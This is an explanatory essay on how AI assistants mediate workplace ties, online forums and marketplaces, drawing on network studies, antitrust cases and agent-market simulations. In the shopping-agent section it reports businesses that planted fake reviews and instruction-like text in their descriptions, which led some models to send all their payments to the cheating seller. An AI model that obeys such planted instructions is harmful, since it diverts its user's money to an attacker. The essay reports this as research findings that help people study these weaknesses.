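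Larger studies of behaviour are harder to interpret. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied open-source developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. LaMontagne, in *Beyond Productivity*, reports that the research covered more than 187,000 developers. Those with free early access worked more independently, and project management, such as discussing bugs and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 25% as a share of their tasks. But the share of discussion also falls when a developer has as many discussions as before and writes much more code.

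Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 6,000 workers at 66 large firms for six months each and gave half of them an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Workers who used the tool spent about three fewer hours a week on email, a 25% drop, but behaviour that people could change only by coordinating with others stayed much the same. Less time on email may mean less contact, or just faster reading and writing.

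Managers may also break up groups themselves. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and found that individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it. A manager who concludes that pairs are unnecessary will stop forming them, and two employees who might have got to know each other over a project will not have that chance.

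### Strangers on public forums

Public question sites show a much sharper decline. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall came mainly from newer users with few social ties to the site.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The advanced share could have risen even if the number of advanced questions did not. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics that earlier questions had covered well.

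On a smaller sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, the number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from about three hours to almost thirteen. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also found that experts had started leaving before this decline. The site's highest-rated users wrote 54% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 11% in 2022, so AI can't be responsible for most of that drop.

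The forum is a path between people who know things and people who need to know them, even if two strangers who exchange one question and answer there don't have a regular tie. AI models have partly taken its place. Han and colleagues point out that AI developers trained earlier models on data from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and that OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024. A programmer can now get an answer that originated with a volunteer without either of them knowing the other exists, and the volunteer never hears that the answer no longer works.

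People still ask strangers for advice in some online communities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. That rise could be chance, but the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide a substantial decline in posts written by people.

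Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Some kinds of community were already shrinking quickly relative to others, and a careless researcher could have blamed AI. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release but had been losing about 18% a year before it. The estimate for Stack Overflow could have the same problem, since it came from a comparison with other websites, although a 90% drop on the Ethereum site would be hard to explain this way.

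The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had yet to try ChatGPT. A later one covering 2024 and 2025 found a 24% rise in advice posts, but Google changed how it displayed Reddit in the same period. Reddit may also be less affected by ChatGPT because some people want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing, which a programmer with an error message usually doesn't need.

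Publishers face a similar risk with their readers. A newspaper has a direct tie to someone who opens its website every morning. If she reads an AI summary of its articles instead, the paper loses the chance to show her what else it has written or to sell her a subscription. A summary could also send her to a paper she had never heard of. On Reddit, this second effect may be stronger. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, raised comments in the communities that Google indexes by 12%, with no detectable change in posts. But people go to Reddit partly to write, while most newspaper readers only want to read, so a good summary may be all they need.

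### When ties thin and when they multiply

Whether AI mediation opens a gap probably depends largely on whether the assistant's answer leaves people a reason to talk to each other. If it tells Maya why the invoice is late, she has no reason to call Dev, but if it tells her that Dev spoke to the supplier on Tuesday and may know more, she has more reason to call him than before. A designer can choose between these two answers, and an operator that charges for each question would have an incentive to choose the first.

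Giving an assistant access to company knowledge could increase or reduce contact between employees, because an assistant that has read Dev's notes can either refer people to him or answer in his place. In the technology firm, employees with such an assistant gained contacts, but in the experiment by Chow and colleagues, an assistant with company knowledge had much the same effect on help-seeking as a general one. Access to company knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain why the firm's network grew. Training, the bosses' encouragement or the extra time may have mattered more.

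Ties are also more likely to survive if people use the assistant where colleagues can see it, and if their work regularly raises problems that no document covers. The risk is greatest for newcomers. Maya and Dev have worked together for years, and either could still call the other. Someone who joins after the assistant is introduced may never form those ties, because new recruits usually get to know people by asking simple questions. The office could seem as well connected as ever until the older staff retire.

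### What would settle the question

A convincing test would follow the same workplaces for several years, starting before they adopt the assistant. Researchers should randomise whole offices, because one person's use of an assistant also affects the colleagues who no longer hear from her. Few firms would withhold a useful tool for that long, but a large one could introduce it office by office in random order. Researchers could then compare offices with and without the assistant until the rollout ended.

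The researchers would need to record who contacts whom and how often, but not what people write. Email and calendar records would provide most of this data, and occasional surveys could capture conversations in the corridor. The most useful figure would be the number of pairs of people connected only through the assistant. The average number of contacts per person can hide these pairs, as the example of the recruit who works from home shows. The researchers should count people hired before the assistant arrived separately from those hired after.

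De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, have registered a trial that measures some of this. They planned to hire 330 freelancers, give some of them AI, and log how often they consult a supervisor who has information about the firm and, if they work in pairs, their partner. They also vary whether a pair's bonus depends on expert ratings of the work or on the partner's opinion, which should show whether people keep talking when they have a reason to. The trial is due to end in February 2027. It can test whether AI changes how often people consult each other, but not much about whether AI weakens existing ties, because freelancers on a single project have few of them.

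Switching the assistant off for a day would test dependence more directly. If Maya rings Dev and has her answer by lunchtime, their tie was only dormant. If she doesn't know whom to ask, or Dev no longer knows what she works on, the gap is real.

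## What do digital platforms and shopping agents show about profiting from the middle?

The assistant in the hospital finance office earned nothing from the colleagues who came to depend on it, but digital platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Google's advertising exchange have long charged the people they connect, and courts are examining how they do it. Their record gives some idea of what a company could gain if AI agents took over the work of connecting people.

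### How a platform takes its share

Suppose Priya makes desk lamps and sells most of them through an online marketplace. She sees her own orders, while the platform sees what thousands of shoppers search for and what every lamp-maker charges. The platform decides which lamps appear first and what fee she pays. It can forbid her to include a leaflet with her lamps that invites customers to her own website. If her brass lamp sells well, the platform can order a similar one from a factory and rank it above hers.

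How much the platform can charge depends on how many of her customers would follow her if she left. Say each lamp sells for £20 more than it costs her to make. On her own website she would keep the whole £20, but only from the share of customers, *s*, who would find her there. She is therefore better off staying as long as the platform's fee per lamp is below

$$f_{\max}=20\times(1-s)$$

If half would follow her, the platform can charge up to £10. If a fifth would, it can charge up to £16. If none would, the platform is an essential intermediary and can ask for almost all of the £20, much as the sole intermediary did in the London trading experiment.

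This is why rules about contact are worth money to a platform. If it bans the leaflet, or punishes Priya for offering a lower price on her own site, fewer customers will follow her and the platform can raise its fee. The formula doesn't include the number of lamps she sells, but the platform's size still matters, because shoppers who can find every lamp in one place have little reason to look elsewhere.

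Only part of the fee is a broker's rent. The Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that platforms also help people find products, vet sellers and sort out problems, and that their scale lets them do this more cheaply. Priya would have to pay for some of these services herself if she left the platform.

### Google's advertising exchange

A newspaper that sells advertising space on its website uses a program called an ad server to choose which advertisement each reader sees. The ad server can offer the space on an exchange, which holds an auction where advertisers bid through a buying tool. Google owns a major product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords. Google can therefore be the only intermediary between a newspaper and an advertiser.

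In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegal monopolies in online advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) summarises the ruling as finding that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange and adopted dozens of policies that held back competitors and tilted auctions in its own favour. Google overcharged publishers for connecting them to advertisers.

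Google's Last Look policy let its exchange see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $2.00 for ad space on a newspaper's website, and an advertiser on Google's exchange would pay up to $2.60. Without knowing the rival bid, Google's exchange might bid $2.40. With Last Look, it can bid $2.01, and the newspaper gets 39 cents less. Google had an information advantage because rivals' bids passed through its ad server, and a control advantage because it set the order of bidding.

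The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell the exchange and the ad server. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to break up the company and instead ordered it to change how it runs the two products (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX and DFP must both work with Prebid, an open-source system for real-time advertising auctions. AdX must also send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and AdWords must stop favouring Google's own products when it bids.

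These orders create ways around Google's exchange, AdX, so a newspaper should be able to reach the advertisers who use AdWords without going through it. In the laboratory, a second path sharply reduced what intermediaries could charge, but the paths there were equally good, and a computer always chose the cheapest. In this case, Google will build the connections that its competitors depend on, and a court-appointed monitor will oversee it.

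A sale would have changed Google's incentives, since a company that owns only an exchange gains nothing by favouring somebody else's ad server. Montoya, who is openly critical of the decision, describes evidence that when customers objected to one of Google's policies, the company phased it out and found another way to favour itself. A court can forbid only the practices it can describe, so this history is a good reason to doubt the orders will be enough. Brinkema thought that a breakup would be too complex and that the law doesn't require certainty that a monopolist will behave. She also limited the orders to six years, although the plaintiffs asked for fifteen.

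The European Commission has taken the opposite view of the same conduct, saying that only selling part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). The American case may not be over, because the Justice Department has left itself room to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Brinkema gave AI as one reason for caution, since it could disrupt the market for advertisements on ordinary websites. That may well happen if people read AI summaries instead of visiting newspapers' websites. But it would weaken Google's position by leaving newspapers with less advertising space to sell, which would hardly help the publishers that Google overcharged.

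### Amazon's sellers and advertisers

Claims about Amazon are less certain, because the main American case has yet to reach trial. In 2023, 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, accused the company of using monopoly power to keep rivals out. *FTC, 17 States Allege Amazon Has Used ‘Monopoly Power’ to Squash Competition* reports their claim that Amazon had inflated prices on its own marketplace and elsewhere. A marketplace can affect prices elsewhere by penalising sellers who charge less on other sites. If Priya faced such a penalty, a smaller share of her lamp customers would follow her.

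Sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the lawsuit began, according to *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), an article in a magazine whose opinion pages campaign against monopolies. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), but that date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays to a separate Californian case should postpone the Seattle trial.

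On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought another case against Amazon, over the ads that sellers buy to promote products in its search results. They allege that Amazon secretly raised the minimum prices in its ad auctions, costing advertisers at least $20 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026). According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* (2026), the increases affected more than a million brands and sellers over more than seven years. That would average very roughly $20,000 each, though large advertisers presumably paid most of the total.

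The alleged method shows how a broker can use what one party tells it against that party. In a common type of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Priya bids $2.00 for a click and the next bidder offers $1.20, she pays about $1.20. She can safely bid what a click is worth to her because her own bid doesn't set the price. But Amazon also learns from her bid how much she is willing to pay.

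TechSpot reports the claim that Amazon used an internal tool, the "soft reserve", to set a higher minimum price for some ads after bidding ended. If Amazon set a minimum of $1.70 for Priya's click, she would pay 50 cents more and see nothing odd, since the price would still be below her bid. The FTC alleges that this practice affected 70% to 80% of auctions in recent years. Priya could have protected herself by bidding less if she had known about it.

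Amazon disputes the claims and says the FTC misunderstands how advertisers make decisions. Advertisers may well care more about whether an ad brings in sales than about how Amazon sets its price. But a seller whose ads pay for themselves would still rather pay $1.20 a click than $1.70, and she can't object to a rule she doesn't know about.

An AI agent that bargains for Priya would need similar information, such as the lowest price she would accept. A company that runs both the marketplace and her agent could learn that price without holding an auction.

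### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of AI agents, built at Microsoft to find out how such a market might work. Assistant agents represented customers, and service agents represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. In the larger of two versions, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses. Each assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

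A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers set the value of a fully satisfied request at twice the average price of the food. If flautas cost $11 on average and the agent buys them for $10 at a restaurant with both, the customer gains $22 − $10 = $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $10.

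When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the stronger ones still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the amenities. These agents therefore had more trouble finding suitable businesses than dealing with them, which benefits a platform that sells search.

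When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered most. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The gap was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third.

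In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time without waiting for another. This loses nothing when all three offers are equally good, but the agents couldn't know whether a better one was coming. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The marketplace operator would gain even more power because it carries the messages. It could win a favoured restaurant most of the trade by delaying its rivals' proposals by a second. Nobody did this in the simulation, and it wouldn't work on an agent that waited a minute before deciding.

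Some businesses also tried to use their descriptions to manipulate the agents. They invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted text that looked like an instruction to the agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

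### Where a product sits on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested shopping agents on a mock retail site called ACES. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines. The researchers randomly assigned the products' positions, small changes to their prices and ratings, and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so they could tell how much each feature affected the agent's choice.

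If position made no difference, an agent would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner about 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row, where it would choose a product about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

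This seems to conflict with *Magentic Marketplace*, where the stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were little affected by the order of search results. One likely reason is that agents in that market could question the businesses before choosing, whereas agents in ACES had only the information on the page. Position may matter most when an agent has little other information.

The ACES estimates also show how much a platform's favour could be worth. The researchers modelled each choice with a score for every product, and a higher score means a better chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the score. A price increase subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new price and the old. The two cancel out when

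$$\frac{\text{new price}}{\text{old price}}=e^{1.060/1.623}\approx 1.92$$

A seller with the label could therefore charge 92% more and sell just as many. The same calculation for other features gives these price increases:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
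| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are probably unreliable, because the researchers kept their changes small enough not to transform the market, and no one knows whether an agent would accept a doubled price. But the platform assigns the top two items in the table, while sellers earn good ratings and reviews from customers. A platform that let sellers bid for its recommendation could collect much of the label's value.

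Ordinary advertising worked less well on these agents. A "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9% if its position stayed the same, though sellers might still buy advertisements to get a place in the top row. Because the agents favored products the platform recommended over those labeled as advertisements, a platform would have a reason to make the two harder to tell apart.

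Allouah and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the combinations of product and shopping agent, this had no detectable effect. In the others the effect could be large, and one mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share with GPT-4.1. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the shopping agent. If every seller did the same, many of these gains would presumably disappear.

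The researchers showed the rewriting model every competitor's market share, which few real sellers would know. A platform already has these figures. It could sell rewriting as a service, as Allouah and colleagues suggest, and its advice would probably be better than any Priya could buy elsewhere.

Sellers would also depend on the companies that develop the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25%. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Some products lost sales and others gained them, although the products hadn't changed. All the models in both simulations date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not have these biases or may have different ones.

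### Agents that traded real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold things on behalf of the company's employees. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel without going back to the employees for approval. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the goods included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In a survey afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service.

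Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, some used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew who had which model until the end. According to PYMNTS, the model's capability affected the deals. If that holds in larger markets, a company could charge for a stronger bargaining agent as well as for access to the market.

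The experiment shows that people can trade through agents without a shopping platform to list the goods and take a fee. But these buyers and sellers were colleagues, so there was little need to vet strangers or protect anyone from fraud. Anthropic also did much of a platform's work by supplying all the agents and the channel, and by running software that chose at random which agent could act next. Agents in the Microsoft simulation strongly favoured the first proposal, so a commercial operator that set the order of turns could greatly influence who sold what.

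### Will agents make platforms unnecessary?

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues argue that agents could make platforms much less important. Platforms became powerful partly because it is tedious for a shopper to explain what she wants to one business after another. Amazon reduces this work by making every seller describe products in the same format. If the shopper has an assistant and every business has an agent, the assistant can ask 500 lamp-makers whether they have a brass lamp with a two-metre cord, so the shopper doesn't need the standard format. In the earlier formula, more customers could find Priya without the platform, so it would have to lower its fee.

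They expect platforms to survive, since a traveller may still want insurance or help with a dispute. But they expect platforms to compete harder for this work, because an assistant can switch between them with almost no effort. They also expect advertising to change, because an assistant can attend to much more than a person can. Businesses would compete less for attention and more for good feedback from early customers.

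The same paper describes how the opposite could happen if companies restrict whom their agents deal with, as app stores restrict what people can install on a phone. They could do this even if the agents were technically able to talk to anyone. Rothschild and colleagues call these closed markets "agentic walled gardens". In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses free agents that could serve customers only on Meta's platforms. A company with a popular assistant could become a gatekeeper itself, even if the assistant had helped shoppers avoid an earlier one.

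The simulations better support the view that someone will keep a powerful position in the middle. In the Microsoft market, agents made worse choices when they had longer lists, which suggests that they can't easily consult hundreds of businesses. They did best when someone else had picked out three good options. In ACES, agents relied heavily on the platform's ranking and recommendations. Neither result shows whether the gatekeeper would be a shopping platform or the company behind the assistant, and better agents may need less help.

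Figures on shoppers who arrive from AI assistants could help settle this, but only if they show where the sale takes place. If an assistant sends people to Priya's own website, the platform loses its fee. If it sends them to her page on the marketplace, the platform keeps its fee and may gain customers. If they pay inside the assistant, the company that runs it can charge its own fee. A count of visits to shops would not separate the first two cases, and it would leave out both the third case and the lamp-makers that the assistant never mentioned.

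### Why one assistant is not a platform

An assistant that shops for one person has few of a platform's sources of profit. It has information about what its user wants, but it has access only to the prices that sellers choose to show it. If it turns down Priya's lamp, she loses one sale and can still sell to millions of other people without it. It also can't charge her for a listing or stop her from advertising a lower price elsewhere.

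The assistant may also depend on the platform. Today's agents often shop by clicking through websites made for people, and Rothschild and colleagues point out that businesses that rely on advertising have reason to block these agents. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. An assistant that can't use the largest marketplace is less useful to its user, while the marketplace loses only that user's orders.

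A developer whose assistant shops for ten million people is in a much stronger position, because it can see what they all ask for and decide which lamps they hear about. But it has power only over buyers unless sellers also have to accept its terms. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT and a standard for connecting sellers to it. Once sellers need a company's approval to reach its users, the company can set conditions for them, as a marketplace does.

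Even then, the fee it could charge would depend on how easily shoppers could find the same lamp another way. If nine out of ten would still find Priya through a rival assistant or an ordinary search, she would pay at most £2. If most people used one assistant and rarely checked its suggestions, perhaps only one in ten would find her without it, and she would pay up to £18.

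## How long does a broker's advantage last?

The amount an assistant's developer can charge Priya for each lamp depends on how many shoppers would find her without the assistant, and that number can change. A broker can lose its advantage in three ways. The parties may start to deal directly, as Priya's regular customers could if they kept her address. A rival broker may offer to connect them. Or they may find a way to check what the broker tells them, so that the broker still connects them but can't mislead them as easily. Dealing directly and switching to a rival are both forms of bypass.

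### What a sole assistant can earn

In *Structural holes in social networks*, the economists Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2007) modelled what brokers earn when everyone is free to change their ties. Any two people who can reach each other produce a gain of 1, which they split equally if they have a direct tie. If they depend on intermediaries they cannot avoid, each of these essential intermediaries takes the same share as each of the two parties, so with *e* of them everyone gets 1/(*e* + 2). A broker whom the parties could avoid earns nothing, because Goyal and Vega-Redondo assume that brokers on competing paths undercut each other until none of them can charge.

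If all direct ties among the five colleagues in the hospital finance office have lapsed, the assistant connects all ten pairs and takes a third of each pair's gain, so the assistant's side earns 10 × 1/3 = 3.33. Each colleague earns 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, instead of the 2 they would earn if they all talked directly. If the hospital adds a second assistant that all five use, every pair has two paths and both assistants earn zero. If only three colleagues use it, only the three pairs among them have a second path, and the first assistant still earns 7 × 1/3 = 2.33.

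The colleagues can also manage without a second assistant. By talking directly, Maya and Dev would each raise their share from 1/3 to 1/2, so the tie is worth having if it costs each of them less than 1/6. If Dev then starts talking to Omar, Maya can reach Omar through Dev, and she gains another 1/6 without doing anything. The assistant's income falls faster as this chain grows:

| Direct ties in the chain | Pairs that still need the assistant | Assistant's income |
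|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.33 |
| One | 9 | 3.00 |
| Two | 7 | 2.33 |
| Three | 4 | 1.33 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

Four ties end the assistant's income, although six of the ten pairs still have no direct tie. The last person to join the chain gains 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 from a single tie, while Maya and Dev gained only 0.17 each from the first one. Bypass may therefore start slowly and finish quickly. But the model overstates how easy bypass is, because it counts a message that passes through three busy colleagues as equal to one that an assistant delivers at once.

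### Can a broker survive when everyone is free to leave?

Goyal and Vega-Redondo found that a broker's advantage can last. In a large population where each tie costs both sides between 1/6 and 1/2, the only stable network is a star, in which one person has a tie to everybody and the others have no ties among themselves. Any two of the others could each save 1/6 by dealing directly, but the tie would cost each of them more than that.

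A ring seems fairer because nobody in it is essential, so nobody earns anything from brokerage. But two people on opposite sides can form a tie with each other and each drop an old one. This turns the ring into a line with the two of them in the middle, where they earn more from brokering other people's exchanges than they pay brokers for their own. They may not trust each other enough to do this, since each would do better by keeping both old ties while the other dropped one. Distrust can preserve the ring for a while, but breaking any single tie also turns it into a line.

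If people can keep up only a limited number of ties, Goyal and Vega-Redondo expect several connected hubs instead of one. This limit matters less for an AI system, which can deal with millions of people at once.

The sociologists Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008). In their model, everyone tries to minimize their score on Burt's constraint index, and in most of the stable networks people share the advantage evenly. People typically end up in two groups of similar size, with each person tied to everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. With six people, each person connects three pairs in the other group, but the two others in their own group connect the same pairs, so no broker is essential.

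The two models differ mainly in what an extra tie is worth. In a star of six, a person at the edge has a constraint score of 1.00, and a tie to another person at the edge lowers it to 0.92. Anyone who cares only about constraint will want that tie, so the star won't last. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, the same tie saves 1/6 and may cost more than that. That model seems closer to how people decide whether to go round a broker, because a person's constraint score can improve just because they have more contacts. But in the experiment by Choi, Goyal and Moisan, people built their own networks and formed loops rather than stars when only essential intermediaries could earn.

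How long an AI intermediary keeps its advantage therefore depends a lot on how hard it is for its users to deal with each other directly. Colleagues in one office can restore a tie by walking down the corridor, but a café owner and a supplier who share no language may find that bypassing a translation assistant takes more effort than it saves.

### The cost of leaving limits the fee

Suppose Hannah finds a designer, Luis, on a freelance platform and hires him for jobs worth $1,000 each. Moving off the platform would cost them $150 once, to write a contract and arrange payment. It would also cost them *d* dollars a job, because the platform would no longer protect them if one of them cheated. If they expect to do *n* more jobs together, the most the platform can charge per job before they leave is

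$$f_{\max}=d+\frac{150}{n}$$

If they hardly know each other, *d* might be $40. After some successful work, it might fall to $10.

| Jobs still to come | Highest fee when *d* is $40 | Highest fee when *d* is $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 | $160 |
| 3 | $90 | $60 |
| 10 | $55 | $25 |
| 30 | $45 | $15 |

A platform that charges $100 a job would keep Hannah and Luis if they expected to do one job together, but lose them if they expected three. Over a long relationship, the highest fee they would accept approaches *d*, which is what the platform's protection is worth to them. The platform can still profit at that price if it provides the protection cheaply, but it can't charge much for having introduced them years ago.

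Platforms can respond by charging loyal users less. The American Marketing Association's *Platform Exploitation When Service Agents Defect with Customers from Online Service Platforms* (2021) describes research on contractors who take customers with them when they leave. Lowering contractors' fees as they completed more jobs, for example from 30% to 20% after ten, made them more likely to stay. The platform remains the intermediary but gives up part of its rent.

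### Bankers and freelancers

Human brokers can lose their position quickly. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt followed bankers at a large financial organisation for four years. He defined a bridge as a working relationship between people with no close colleagues in common, and found that about nine in ten bridges disappeared within a year. Bankers with more experience of bridges kept them longer.

Many of the bankers' relationships probably lapsed because a deal ended and nobody had a reason to call, so the nine-in-ten loss rate doesn't show how often clients or colleagues bypassed the bankers. Burt also relied on annual evaluations in which bankers named the people they worked with, so a friendly but idle tie would have counted as lost. An AI assistant with permanent access to two people's mailboxes stays connected to both without anyone having to call, so its position is less likely to lapse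 through neglect.

Better evidence of bypass comes from a freelance marketplace that tested a feature meant to increase trust between clients and freelancers. Gu and Zhu's registration of the trial, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018), lists more than 10,000 randomly assigned people and a test period of just under four weeks in early 2015. Their paper *Trust and Disintermediation* (2021) reports that the extra trust made clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But when trust was high enough, it also led more clients to deal with freelancers outside the platform, which offset the extra revenue from the better matches.

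In the example of Hannah and Luis, trust lowers *d*, so a broker that helps strangers trust each other may make itself unnecessary. If an AI intermediary vouches for a builder, for instance, the client could hire him directly for the next job. The intermediary's operator might therefore prefer its customers to trust each other just enough to complete a deal.

Bypass may be very common. *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2021) cites a survey on one of the largest freelance marketplaces, in which about 90% of transactions reportedly involved some bypass. The figure covers one site and relies on self-reports, so it is a poor guide to other markets.

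To bypass a platform, people also need a convenient way to talk outside it. Gu (2024) studied this using the blocking of Skype in mainland China as a natural experiment. An earlier draft of her research reported that losing outside channels reduced bypass, especially in jobs that needed a lot of communication. AI tools that translate calls or draft contracts could increase bypass by making it easier to deal without the platform.

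### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about a partial bypass. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for users. They still buy from Amazon but no longer have to look through its pages, so Amazon has less influence over what they see.

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a large platform would resist this. The platform sells advertisers prominent positions on its pages and uses data on what people do there to improve its advertising and recommendations. An agent can skip the advertisements and collect data on its users' choices for its own developer. Once people begin their shopping with the agent, advertisers might pay the developer instead of the platform. A platform can offer its own agent, but users may still prefer a general one that can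 also book a flight and a taxi, which Amazon's can't. Lin and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how much revenue platforms have lost.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to make its agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

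On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity's agent entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even if the account holders had agreed. Her order never took effect because it was paused while Perplexity appealed, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Law360 reported that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements.

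The appeals court reversed the decision on 4 August, largely because only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent as her tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the agent might not choose the best price or product.

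The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could criminalize people for simply using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

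Perplexity's victory is narrow, because the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, and the case continues. An agent that acted more independently, or whose developer's servers contacted Amazon directly, might break those laws. Amazon can also still sue over its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite a discouraging precedent for Perplexity. In 2022, hiQ Labs won an appeal under the same federal law over its collection of public data from LinkedIn. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

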